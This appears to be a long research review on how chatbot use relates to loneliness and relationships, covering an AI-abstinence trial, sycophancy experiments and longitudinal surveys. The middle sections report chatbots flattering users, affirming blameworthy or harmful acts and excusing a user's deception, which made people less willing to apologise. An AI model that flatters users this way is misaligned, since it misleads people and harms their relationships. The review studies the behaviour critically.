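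Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered another survey. Loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations lower in the two-week group than in the control group (*p* = 0.016). This does not show that the benefit grew after the break, because the estimates from the two surveys come from different statistical models and partly different people, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations each, although neither difference had been significant when the break ended. Mood and general well-being still did not differ between the groups.

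People were free to use AI again by then, but the two-week group reported spending much less time on it than the control group did (β = −0.43). The lower loneliness may therefore reflect continued lighter use rather than a lasting effect of the break. ChatGPT usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or minutes. These records are imprecise and cover only one assistant, so they neither confirm nor disprove what people reported.

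### Account age and daily use

Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (β = −0.109, *p* = 0.021). If the researchers standardised account age as they did their outcomes, the model predicts a fall of about 0.21 for someone whose account was one standard deviation older than average, and almost no change for someone whose account was one standard deviation newer than average.

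Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant becomes a bigger part of people's routines over time, so losing it changes more of their day. That is plausible, but they could not randomise account age. People who signed up early may have different jobs or social lives from those who signed up recently, and these differences may affect how they respond to a break.

How long people used AI each day made no difference (β = 0.002, *p* = 0.965). This fits poorly with the simplest version of displacement, in which hours with a chatbot replace hours with people, because someone who loses two hours of AI a day should then have more time for friends than someone who loses 20 minutes. But minutes of use may be a poor measure of lost contact, since a question that an assistant answers in ten seconds might otherwise have started a ten-minute conversation with a colleague. People also estimate their own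 usage badly, which would make a real relationship harder to detect.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) describes a similar pattern among about 2,000 users of its assistant, Claude. Their well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The study is correlational, and it concerns general well-being, which did not change in Zhao and colleagues' trial.

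### Asking a person instead

Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to displacement through practical use. In their explanation, people without an assistant ask one another for help and get company along with the answer. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Because an assistant is always available and using one avoids the awkwardness of imposing on someone, people may stop asking others for help without deciding to see less of them.

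At the end of the break, the two-week group wrote about how their social interactions had changed. Of their answers, 41.5% described improvements, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed interactions. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned going to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI.

That figure is probably a minimum, because the question did not ask about help and people write down only what comes to mind. Even so, it is too low to explain the result by itself. If those 7.7% accounted for the whole average drop in loneliness, each of them would have had to improve by about 1.3 standard deviations (0.10 ÷ 0.077), which is implausibly large for two weeks of asking for help with things like recipes. Either many more people did the same without mentioning it, or something else contributed. In 18.8% of the answers, people described seeking more interaction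 in general, such as staying longer in conversations. Another 8.5% described feeling more present or genuine when they talked to others.

The researchers also used a mediation analysis to test whether changes in social life one week into the break could account for loneliness at the end. They estimated an effect of −0.025 standard deviations through time spent socialising (confidence interval −0.057 to −0.001) and −0.054 through satisfaction with social interactions (−0.104 to −0.010). Measuring the intermediate step first improves on surveys that measure everything at once. But people who began to feel less lonely in the first few days may have gone out more as a result.

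More importantly, the analysis did not include asking for help. It supports the claim that better social lives made people less lonely, but not that their social lives improved because they took their questions to one another. The analysis was also exploratory, and the estimate for time spent socialising only just excludes zero.

Other research makes the missing step more believable. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that using language models for work tasks reduced people's intentions to seek help from colleagues. This is the reverse of the change Zhao and colleagues propose, although the study measured intentions rather than behaviour. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) reports interviews with 17 computing students at seven North American universities, who increasingly took questions to AI instead of classmates. Some felt isolated and missed solving problems with friends, but the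 sample is too small to show how common these experiences are.

The students also described asking a classmate for help and receiving a chatbot's output or a suggestion to ask a chatbot. Someone who gives up AI while the people around them still use it may get less conversation from asking a question than they would have a few years ago. Giving up AI might have a larger effect if a whole workplace did it at once, but a trial of scattered individuals cannot test this.

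### Volunteers, dropouts and screen time

The main text of Zhao and colleagues' paper has no limitations section, but several limitations that Allcott and colleagues list for their social media trial also apply here. The first is who takes part. Everyone in Zhao and colleagues' trial was willing to go without AI for $40 a week. Someone whose job depends on an assistant would probably have refused, so the results apply best to people who can manage without one.

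Participants also knew how long they had agreed to abstain. People on a two-week break may have expected to feel closer to others, or made a point of seeing friends because they had given something up. The one-day control group reduces this problem but does not remove it, since giving something up for one day is a much smaller sacrifice. Mood and general well-being did not change, which suggests that people were not simply reporting improvement in everything, but they could still have had expectations about their social lives in particular.

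The increase in social support deserves some caution for the same reason. The researchers based this measure on the Lubben questions, which count relatives and friends, and those counts should not change much in two weeks. Perhaps people who asked a cousin for advice then counted the cousin as someone they could call on, or perhaps people felt better supported and answered more generously.

Dropouts are a bigger concern. The final survey reached 86% of the two-week group but only 74% of the control group, even though the one-day break was partly meant to prevent such a gap. Money may explain the difference, since the two-week group had an $80 bonus at stake and the control group had $5.71. If the control participants who left were doing well and those who stayed were lonelier, the two-week break would look more helpful than it was.

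A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the control group had also kept 86% of its members, the extra people would have made up about 14% of its respondents (11.7 ÷ 86). To erase the whole difference in loneliness, they would have had to be about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than the controls who stayed, after adjusting for initial loneliness. People who merely stopped answering surveys are unlikely to differ that much. However, a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations would be enough to make the result non-significant. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the missing people and got similar estimates, but this corrects only for characteristics the researchers measured.

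The effect is also smaller than the trial was designed to find. As Dolan notes, the researchers planned for differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations. With the precision they achieved, an estimate had to be about 0.09 or more to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, the trial would have detected it only if chance made the estimate almost twice as large. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by analysing all the surveys together instead of comparing only the first and last. An analysis closer to the plan gave estimates of similar size and direction.

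Early estimates can shrink in larger trials, as they did in social media research. Seven earlier trials of at least a week without social media found that well-being improved by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues, whose sample was about 20 times larger than any of those, found improvements of 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram.

Finally, people may have benefited from spending less time on screens in general. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues blocked participants' mobile internet access for two weeks in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025). Participants' well-being and mental health improved, and they spent more time socialising in person, according to Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025), so a break from something other than AI can evidently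 bring people together too. Only about a quarter of them lasted the full two weeks, as McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* reports. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 9.2% of answers credited free time or fewer distractions from devices, slightly more than mentioned asking people for help.

Reduced screen time may not explain the benefit, because people who give up one app often open another. When Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use, people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it that way. Zhao and colleagues' participants could still use the rest of the internet. If screen time were the main cause, heavier AI users should also have benefited more, but they did not. The paper does not list total screen time among its outcomes, so this explanation remains possible.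 A trial could test it by blocking AI for one group and a video app for another, then recording whom people in each group asked for help.

### Why supplied chatbots had no such effect

If removing AI makes people less lonely, supplying it might make them lonelier. The trials that supplied a chatbot did not show this, but most could not have detected the effect that Zhao and colleagues report.

In the month-long trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, every group talked to an AI. If using any AI displaces a little human contact, all the groups would have lost it equally, and comparing them would not reveal the loss. Guingrich and Graziano's comparison of Replika with word games was too small to detect an effect of 0.10. So was the trial UBC describes, which split 296 students into three groups.

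The trials also changed different parts of people's lives. Many participants who received a chatbot probably kept using ChatGPT for recipes and emails as before. Ten minutes discussing feelings or politics with an AI does not replace asking a colleague a question. Zhao and colleagues removed the practical uses that might replace such questions, often from people who had relied on them for a long time. The near-zero effect predicted for newer accounts is at least consistent with the null results among people who had just received a chatbot.

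Both sets of results could therefore be correct, but a break from AI might also have benefits of its own while ordinary use does no corresponding harm. A direct test would give people who don't use AI an assistant for everyday tasks and follow them for a year or more. Zhao and colleagues point out that such experiments will become harder to run as the number of people who don't use AI shrinks.

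## Experiments on flattering advice and close relationships

A chatbot could weaken a relationship without taking any time away from it. Suppose a man quarrels with his sister over who should look after their mother, then tells a chatbot about it, giving only his side. A sycophantic chatbot will tell him that he acted reasonably, whether or not he did. He may then wait for his sister to apologise, and the quarrel may drag on even though they speak as often as before.

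Sycophancy could also raise what people expect of their friends, as Ibrahim and colleagues propose. Researchers have tested these two routes in separate experiments.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, with human judgments. On average, the models explicitly affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

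The researchers tested the models on three sets of text. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second set was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models affirmed 51% of them. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as lying to an employer or forging a signature, and the models affirmed 47% of them.

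The 48% and 49% appear to be percentage points, since the paper presents them as differences from the human rate. If so, the models affirmed users in about 87% of the general requests (the human rate of 39% plus 48 points).

The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

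The human rate of affirmation for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked only posts that the community had condemned. A fair judge would sometimes disagree with the community and so score above zero, but would be unlikely to reach 51%. The results held when Cheng and colleagues used paid online workers as the human baseline. But both baselines consist of strangers, who have little reason to spare anyone's feelings. Friends often take people's side, so the comparison does not show that chatbots flatter people more than their friends do.

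Later systems may flatter less. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found it in 9% of those conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then changed its training data, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often in relationship guidance as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. These rates are not comparable with the 49%, because the classifier also measured other things, such as whether Claude kept to its position when a user challenged it.

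### Apologies and being in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum. In each, the community had blamed the person who posted, while GPT-4o's reply had supported that person. Participants read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the community, and then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight turns.

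Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were after sycophantic replies than after non-sycophantic ones, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
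|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

These effects are large for a single exchange. They were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about those and knew more about them than the AI did. In the live chat, willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10%. That result is the best guide to ordinary use, because the sycophantic model in the chat affirmed people about as often as leading commercial systems do.

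In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. The letters are closer to behaviour than ratings are, but participants wrote them for researchers, and the experiments did not track what people did afterwards or how their relationships fared.

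The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which suggests that part of the harm may come from what they leave out. The man in the quarrel might think again if the chatbot asked how the argument had looked to his sister.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Social psychologist Anat Perry wrote the study's accompanying commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026). In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry said of subtle flattery that "it makes us feel good".

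People may not notice a chatbot's flattery, because it rarely takes the form of telling them outright that they are right. Stanford (2026) gives the example of someone who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model's response attributed the deception to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

### Changing the tone or the label

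At least for judgments about a conflict, what a chatbot's reply endorses seems to matter more than how friendly it sounds. To test whether a colder manner protects people from being swayed, Cheng and colleagues wrote both sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies in two styles, one warm and human-like, the other neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how far people felt in the right or how willing they were to make amends. This result is relevant to interpreting the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which relationship-seeking models became more sycophantic as they became warmer.

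In the next experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. An AI had written all the replies, and the wording was identical. People who thought a person had written the reply trusted it more and rated it higher. Yet the label did not significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either judgment, which suggests that people can trust a source less and still be influenced by it.

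The experiment shows that a label does not remove the effect, but it provides weaker evidence on whether a label reduces it. The effect on people's sense of being in the right was 1.55 points, and a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the experiment could reliably detect only a reduction of about 0.7 points or more, nearly half of the effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) also reports disappointing results for explicit warnings about flattery.

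Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective, and participants often described the sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest". Perceived objectivity was not randomised, so people may also have called an adviser objective because its verdict had persuaded them.

### What a flattering reply replaces

The non-sycophantic replies in these experiments disapproved of the user's actions, so the results combine the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism, and the two could differ greatly in size. For example, people given no advice might rate themselves 4.5 out of 7 for being in the right. If flattery raised that to 5 and criticism lowered it to 4, the difference would be one point, about what the live chat produced, but flattery would account for only half of it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. They report that people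 often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval, which suggests that a neutral comparison would have produced a smaller difference.

Those experiments also had no group that used no AI, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In their own experiment, which included such a group, they gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing, sharing money with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made the decision without a chat, after a chat with an ordinary AI, or after a chat with an AI instructed to be more sycophantic.

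The ordinary AI was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported a person's initial leaning than one that opposed it. Chatting with it still moved people away from their leanings, and people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Accuracy on questions with a correct answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the moderating effect disappeared with the more sycophantic AI, but it did not push people significantly further towards their leanings than no chat.

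The result contradicted the prediction of 82.3% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, who had expected AI to push people further in the direction they were leaning. The likely explanation is that the AI supplied enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. This may not hold for a quarrel between siblings. An AI can explain the risks of a share portfolio, but it depends on the user for a fair account of what a sister said or meant.

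Ibrahim and colleagues mainly compared sycophantic AI with a neutral AI, which neither affirmed nor challenged the user. In an additional test, they found that sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more. This doesn't contradict the finding about being in the right, since someone can feel more justified without thinking worse of the other person. But it is what we would expect if much of the difference in the earlier experiments arose because criticism made people more contrite. There is strong evidence that flattery makes people less conciliatory than a critical adviser would, but only weak evidence that it makes them less conciliatory than they would have been on their own.

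The right comparison depends on what the chatbot replaces. If the man in the quarrel would otherwise have asked a friend who told him to ring his sister, the critical reply is the right comparison. If he would have brooded alone or asked a friend who always takes his side, the experiments probably exaggerate the harm.

People also don't always owe an apology. In the imagined disputes, outsiders had blamed the participant, but nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. Someone whose partner blames them for everything may be better off feeling more in the right.

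Interviews suggest that AI can help the same person both by changing their mind and by supporting their view. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a young American says that talking to an AI made him realise he had to apologise, but that on other occasions its agreement strengthened his conviction. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), half of the interviewees said that AI helped them manage their relationships. They also tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to communicate well on their own. Such accounts can't establish how common these outcomes are, but a study that compares only flattery with criticism would miss them.

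### Support, effort and satisfaction

The second route, through what people expect of their friends, has less evidence and smaller effects. Ibrahim and colleagues examined it in five studies with 3,075 participants, using GPT-4o in each. They created the neutral AI by having the model write an ordinary reply, then removing any validating language in a second step. Two of the researchers also worked on the experiments about apologies, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

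In the first study, 228 people described a situation in which they wanted advice and rated how important different kinds of support would be from either someone close to them or an AI. People associated emotional support and esteem support, which makes a person feel valued and capable, with friends and family. In the second study, 391 people talked to an AI about their situation, and those with the sycophantic version received more of both kinds of support than those with the neutral one. A flattering chatbot thus seems to offer within minutes the kinds of support people usually seek from those closest to them.

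The third study tested whether talking to a sycophantic AI changes what people expect from the person they would normally ask for advice. Each of 592 people named such a person, discussed a matter with an AI, and then predicted how discussing it with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood than those who had talked to a neutral one (*d* = 0.18). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic group expected more effort than about 57% of the neutral group. The effect was no stronger or weaker when the confidant was a closer friend or relative.

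People made this prediction right after a chat and didn't go on to have the conversation, which might have been easier than they feared. The expectation could still matter, because someone who dreads explaining a problem may never bring it up.

Ibrahim and colleagues studied the effects over a longer period. They randomly assigned 1,400 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. The sample matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from topics in which someone had taken or was considering a questionable step, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help. The researchers picked these topics because uncritical agreement could do harm there, so the results may overstate the effects of flattery in more ordinary conversations.

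By the end, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to turn to it for personal advice as to close friends and family. This preference was one of four main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance to test. The others were how well people felt understood by other people, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they saw themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues don't list a change in any of these three among their main conclusions.

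Satisfaction with real-life interactions (5.51 with the sycophantic AI, 5.70 with the neutral one) and time spent with others were not primary outcomes. Researchers who test many secondary and exploratory outcomes are more likely to find a difference by chance, so the satisfaction result should be replicated in a study where satisfaction is the primary outcome. The estimate is also imprecise, because with about 350 people in each group, a *d* of 0.20 is compatible with a true effect between about 0.05 and 0.35.

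The researchers tracked satisfaction and time with others in surveys during the three weeks, but the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys. The 0.19-point gap is therefore a difference between users of the sycophantic AI and users of the neutral AI. It does not establish that the sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with other people than they would have been without any AI. The gap could also have arisen because the neutral AI made its users more satisfied and the sycophantic AI did not.

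Participants' mood and emotional well-being did not differ between the three kinds of AI. Kirk and colleagues likewise found no effect of relationship-seeking AI on emotional health after a month. If flattery does make friends seem less satisfying, people may not feel any worse, which would make the change harder to notice.

The main effects were not concentrated among people who had few social ties, were agreeable or had high trust in AI. This is evidence against the idea that sycophancy harms only isolated or credulous people. But trials need many more participants to compare subgroups than to detect an overall effect, and these analyses did not test whether people who understood AI better were less affected.

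### Why people choose flattery

In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. The order in which people tried the systems did not explain the preference.

People who chose the sycophantic AI mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were not significantly more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging AI more often said its advice was objective. This analysis was exploratory, and people had exchanged only three messages with each system. With longer use, they might come to care more about good advice than about feeling understood.

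Conlon and Schwardmann found nearly the opposite: their participants rated the more sycophantic AI as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The two results are compatible because Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one that had lost its usual validating language, while Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to an AI that already flattered users a lot. People may like a moderate amount of flattery but find more of it irritating or suspicious. They may also want different things from an AI when choosing an investment than when upset about a friend.

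If people always preferred more flattery, competition would push companies to supply more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their AI with 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy. Competition may therefore keep flattery at its present level, which is already high enough to produce the results above.

### Five days with a personalised adviser

Chatbots increasingly remember their users, which could make their advice more persuasive and make friends seem less necessary. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this. For 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, 992 people talked to an AI about relationship topics such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained friendship. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that remembered nothing, one that received summaries of earlier conversations,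 or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

People felt closer to the AI with each session, but personalisation did not significantly affect this. It also did not make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

Personalisation at first made people less inclined to take the AI's advice (*d* = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the profile). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that seems to know too much too early may feel intrusive. But the AI's memory was empty on the first day, so its instructions on how to personalise replies are a likelier cause, at least in the memory group. Willingness to take advice rose over the week in every group, and the profile group closed about half of its initial gap.

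The social findings are harder to interpret. After five days, people whose AI had no personal information or only a memory were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than at the start. People whose AI had a profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Compared with the group without personalisation, they ended up significantly more comfortable asking experts (*d* = 0.29), but the difference for friends was not quite significant (*d* = 0.25, *p* = 0.073 after correction).

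Akbulut and colleagues propose that an AI working from a profile seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. But their other results give this explanation little support, because people felt just as close to that AI as to the others and found it just as friendly.

The fall may have had little to do with AI. Every group talked to an AI, so the trial cannot separate the effect of those conversations from the effect of thinking about their topics. One day's topic was a relationship that often drained the participant's energy. Spending a week on such topics might make people warier of asking friends for advice. A group that wrote about the same topics in a journal would have shown whether this was the case.

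## What follow-up surveys, usage records and users' accounts show

The experiments above lasted days or weeks, but friendships usually weaken over months or years. Researchers have studied longer periods by surveying the same people repeatedly and analysing records of their conversations with chatbots. Most people in these studies decide for themselves how to use a chatbot, so the results describe ordinary life better than experiments do, but they are weaker evidence about causes.

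### Loneliness before and after chatbot use

Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly can test whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use, and whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness. In simplified form, they estimate two equations:

- Later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use
- Later chatbot use = *c* × earlier chatbot use + *d* × earlier loneliness

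If *b* is above zero, people who used chatbots more were lonelier in the next survey than others who had been equally lonely in the first. If *d* is above zero, lonelier people later used chatbots more than others who had started with the same level of use. Both can be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested whether social chatbot use predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts such use among more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia. They surveyed participants four times over a year, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, including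 advice on life decisions, conversation and companionship. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use in each survey, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. Feeling more isolated predicted more chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use predicted feeling more isolated over the same interval. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

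In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn's explanation is that social connection is a more stable trait. If so, chatbot use would affect how isolated people feel before it changes how they see themselves.

That is plausible, but a single question is also less reliable than a longer questionnaire, and unreliable answers can create a false result. Someone who is usually lonely might report little isolation after a good week. Their chatbot use would be a better guide to their usual loneliness than their answer. When they reported feeling lonely again in the next survey, chatbot use would seem to have predicted it. Folk and Dunn urge caution about their results because the analyses were exploratory.

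An unmeasured cause could also produce both results. Suppose two people drift away from their colleagues after their employer closes its office. One starts chatting with an AI in the first week and feels lonely only months later, when the invitations stop. The other feels lonely immediately but doesn't try a chatbot until the summer. A survey with enough people like each of them would show chatbot use predicting later loneliness and loneliness predicting later chatbot use, even if neither caused the other.

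Folk and Dunn addressed part of this problem by asking about major life events, such as moving, breaking up, starting a relationship or becoming a parent. People did not use chatbots more after any of these events, although those who had been through a break-up felt less connected four months later. These events are therefore unlikely to explain the link, but questions about events would not capture a gradual change, such as slowly growing apart from friends.

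Only 979 of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey answered all four. If people whose loneliness eased were more likely to skip surveys, the results would make chatbot use look worse than it is.

The link from use to isolation is consistent with the trial that took AI assistants away, in which people became slightly less lonely. But most people in that trial used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the two studies may have measured different effects.

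Trends across whole populations are even harder to attribute to chatbots, because people were already talking less before chatbots became popular. Valeria Pfeifer and a colleague analysed 22 studies in which over 2,000 people carried devices that recorded short samples of their day. They estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

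### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had used the AI companion service Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its chatbots. Of the 1,182 who answered the first survey, 439 answered a second about a year later.

Zhang and colleagues measured how intensively people used chatbots by combining their daily chat time with answers to questions such as whether chatbots had become part of their routine. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later (β = 0.43). A year later, they also tended to use chatbots more for companionship (β = 0.32) and to confide in them more (β = 0.28), after the researchers adjusted for how much people had done each at the start.

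By the second survey, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their relationship with chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

To test the displacement hypothesis, the researchers measured well-being with six questions, including one each on loneliness, belonging and support. The table shows their estimates for intensity of use, in standard deviations.

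| Link | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Use at the start and well-being a year later, apart from any link through later use | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Use at the second survey and time with others in person | −0.17 |
| Time with others in person and well-being | about +0.14 |
| Use and well-being, through time with others | −0.02 |
| Use and well-being, apart from time with others | −0.06 (not significant) |

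The indirect effect of −0.02 is the product of its two links (−0.17 × 0.14). It means that people whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average had well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th. The indirect effects for companionship and for confiding in chatbots were the same size.

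In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, reduced contact accounts for about a quarter of the link between chatbot use and well-being (0.02 of 0.08). The remaining 0.06 is not statistically significant, but it is the larger part, so the estimates don't support their statement that reduced contact "mainly explained" the link.

Timing is a bigger problem, because the measures of chatbot use, time with others and well-being in this comparison all come from the second survey. A month of depression, for example, could account for all three.

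To check whether timing mattered, the researchers simulated how much people might have used chatbots between the two surveys. The link with well-being was always negative, but it weakened as simulated use approached the level people had reported in the first survey. We would expect this if recent use matters most, but also if people turn to chatbots when they are unhappy. The researchers did not test whether people with low well-being went on to use chatbots more, as Folk and Dunn's results suggest they might.

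The loss of nearly two thirds of the sample could also have affected the results. Most of the missing people had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, but people who used chatbots more intensively and people with higher well-being were also less likely to return. If contented heavy users were especially likely to drop out, heavy use would look more harmful than it was. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction but acknowledge that it cannot remove all such bias.

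One-off surveys can't resolve the question either, and two of them had opposite results for people with few social ties. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes earlier research from the same laboratory that found lower well-being among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions.

In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not. The difference was larger among those with weaker human ties. But among these users, those who were more emotionally dependent were lonelier. These results could reflect who chooses to use AI for company rather than how using it affects them.

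### Early signs of problematic use

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, studied whether people's reasons for using AI predict later trouble controlling their use. At the end of a five-week experiment with chatbots, participants rated four motives for using AI: to escape stress or problems, to relieve loneliness or have something to interact with, to be entertained, and to find information or learn. A year later, 114 US adults from the experiment answered ten questions about problematic use, such as whether their use was hard to control or interfered with tasks and sleep.

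All four motives predicted problematic use. People whose overall motivation was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.37 points higher on the five-point scale. People with any social motive scored about half a point higher than those with none, as did people with any escape motive compared with those without one.

Few of the participants had a serious problem, though. The average score was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. The results therefore mostly distinguish participants with no difficulty from those with a little, and may not apply to severe cases. The researchers also didn't measure problematic use at the start, so some participants may already have had difficulties when they rated their motives.

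Suh and colleagues argue that what people use AI for matters more than how often they use it. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, compared with 22% for frequency of use. For practical motives, emotional use accounted for 94%. The researchers warn that these percentages are unstable in such a small sample. They suggest that someone who begins with practical tasks may drift towards emotional use and then find it hard to stop.

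This is a useful hypothesis, but the study could not show the drift because it measured people's purpose for using AI only once, in the same survey as problematic use. The two measures also overlap. The adapted problematic-use scale covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so people who use AI to manage their feelings will tend to score higher on it even if they fully control their use.

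Frequency may also look less important than it is because the researchers measured it coarsely. They recorded how often people used their most-used platform, with "multiple times per day" as the highest answer. Someone who asked three quick questions a day would get the same score as someone who chatted for five hours.

Problematic use at the one-year follow-up was correlated with loneliness at that time (0.29) but barely with loneliness at the start (0.03). Loneliness may therefore have developed alongside problematic use or because of it. But with only 114 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of earlier loneliness.

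The original experiment is one of the few to measure the long-term effects of assigned chatbot use. In 2024, researchers asked one group to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while another group used the internet and AI as normal. A year later, the groups did not differ significantly in problematic use, loneliness or social connectedness.

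The chatbot group was somewhat lonelier (*p* = 0.024), but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. A large lasting effect of those five weeks is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one in either direction is still possible.

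### How much use is personal

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Conversation records avoid this problem, and companies hold enough of them for researchers to study a representative sample of users.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. According to the HBS AI Institute, the sample contained about 1.1 million conversations, and no one on the research team saw the messages. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play.

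This is good evidence that companionship was not the main use of ChatGPT in the period covered, which ended in July 2025. It does not mean that few people used it that way, since 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is more than 47 million messages a day. The figure also excludes apps such as Character.AI and Replika, where a much larger share of conversation is personal.

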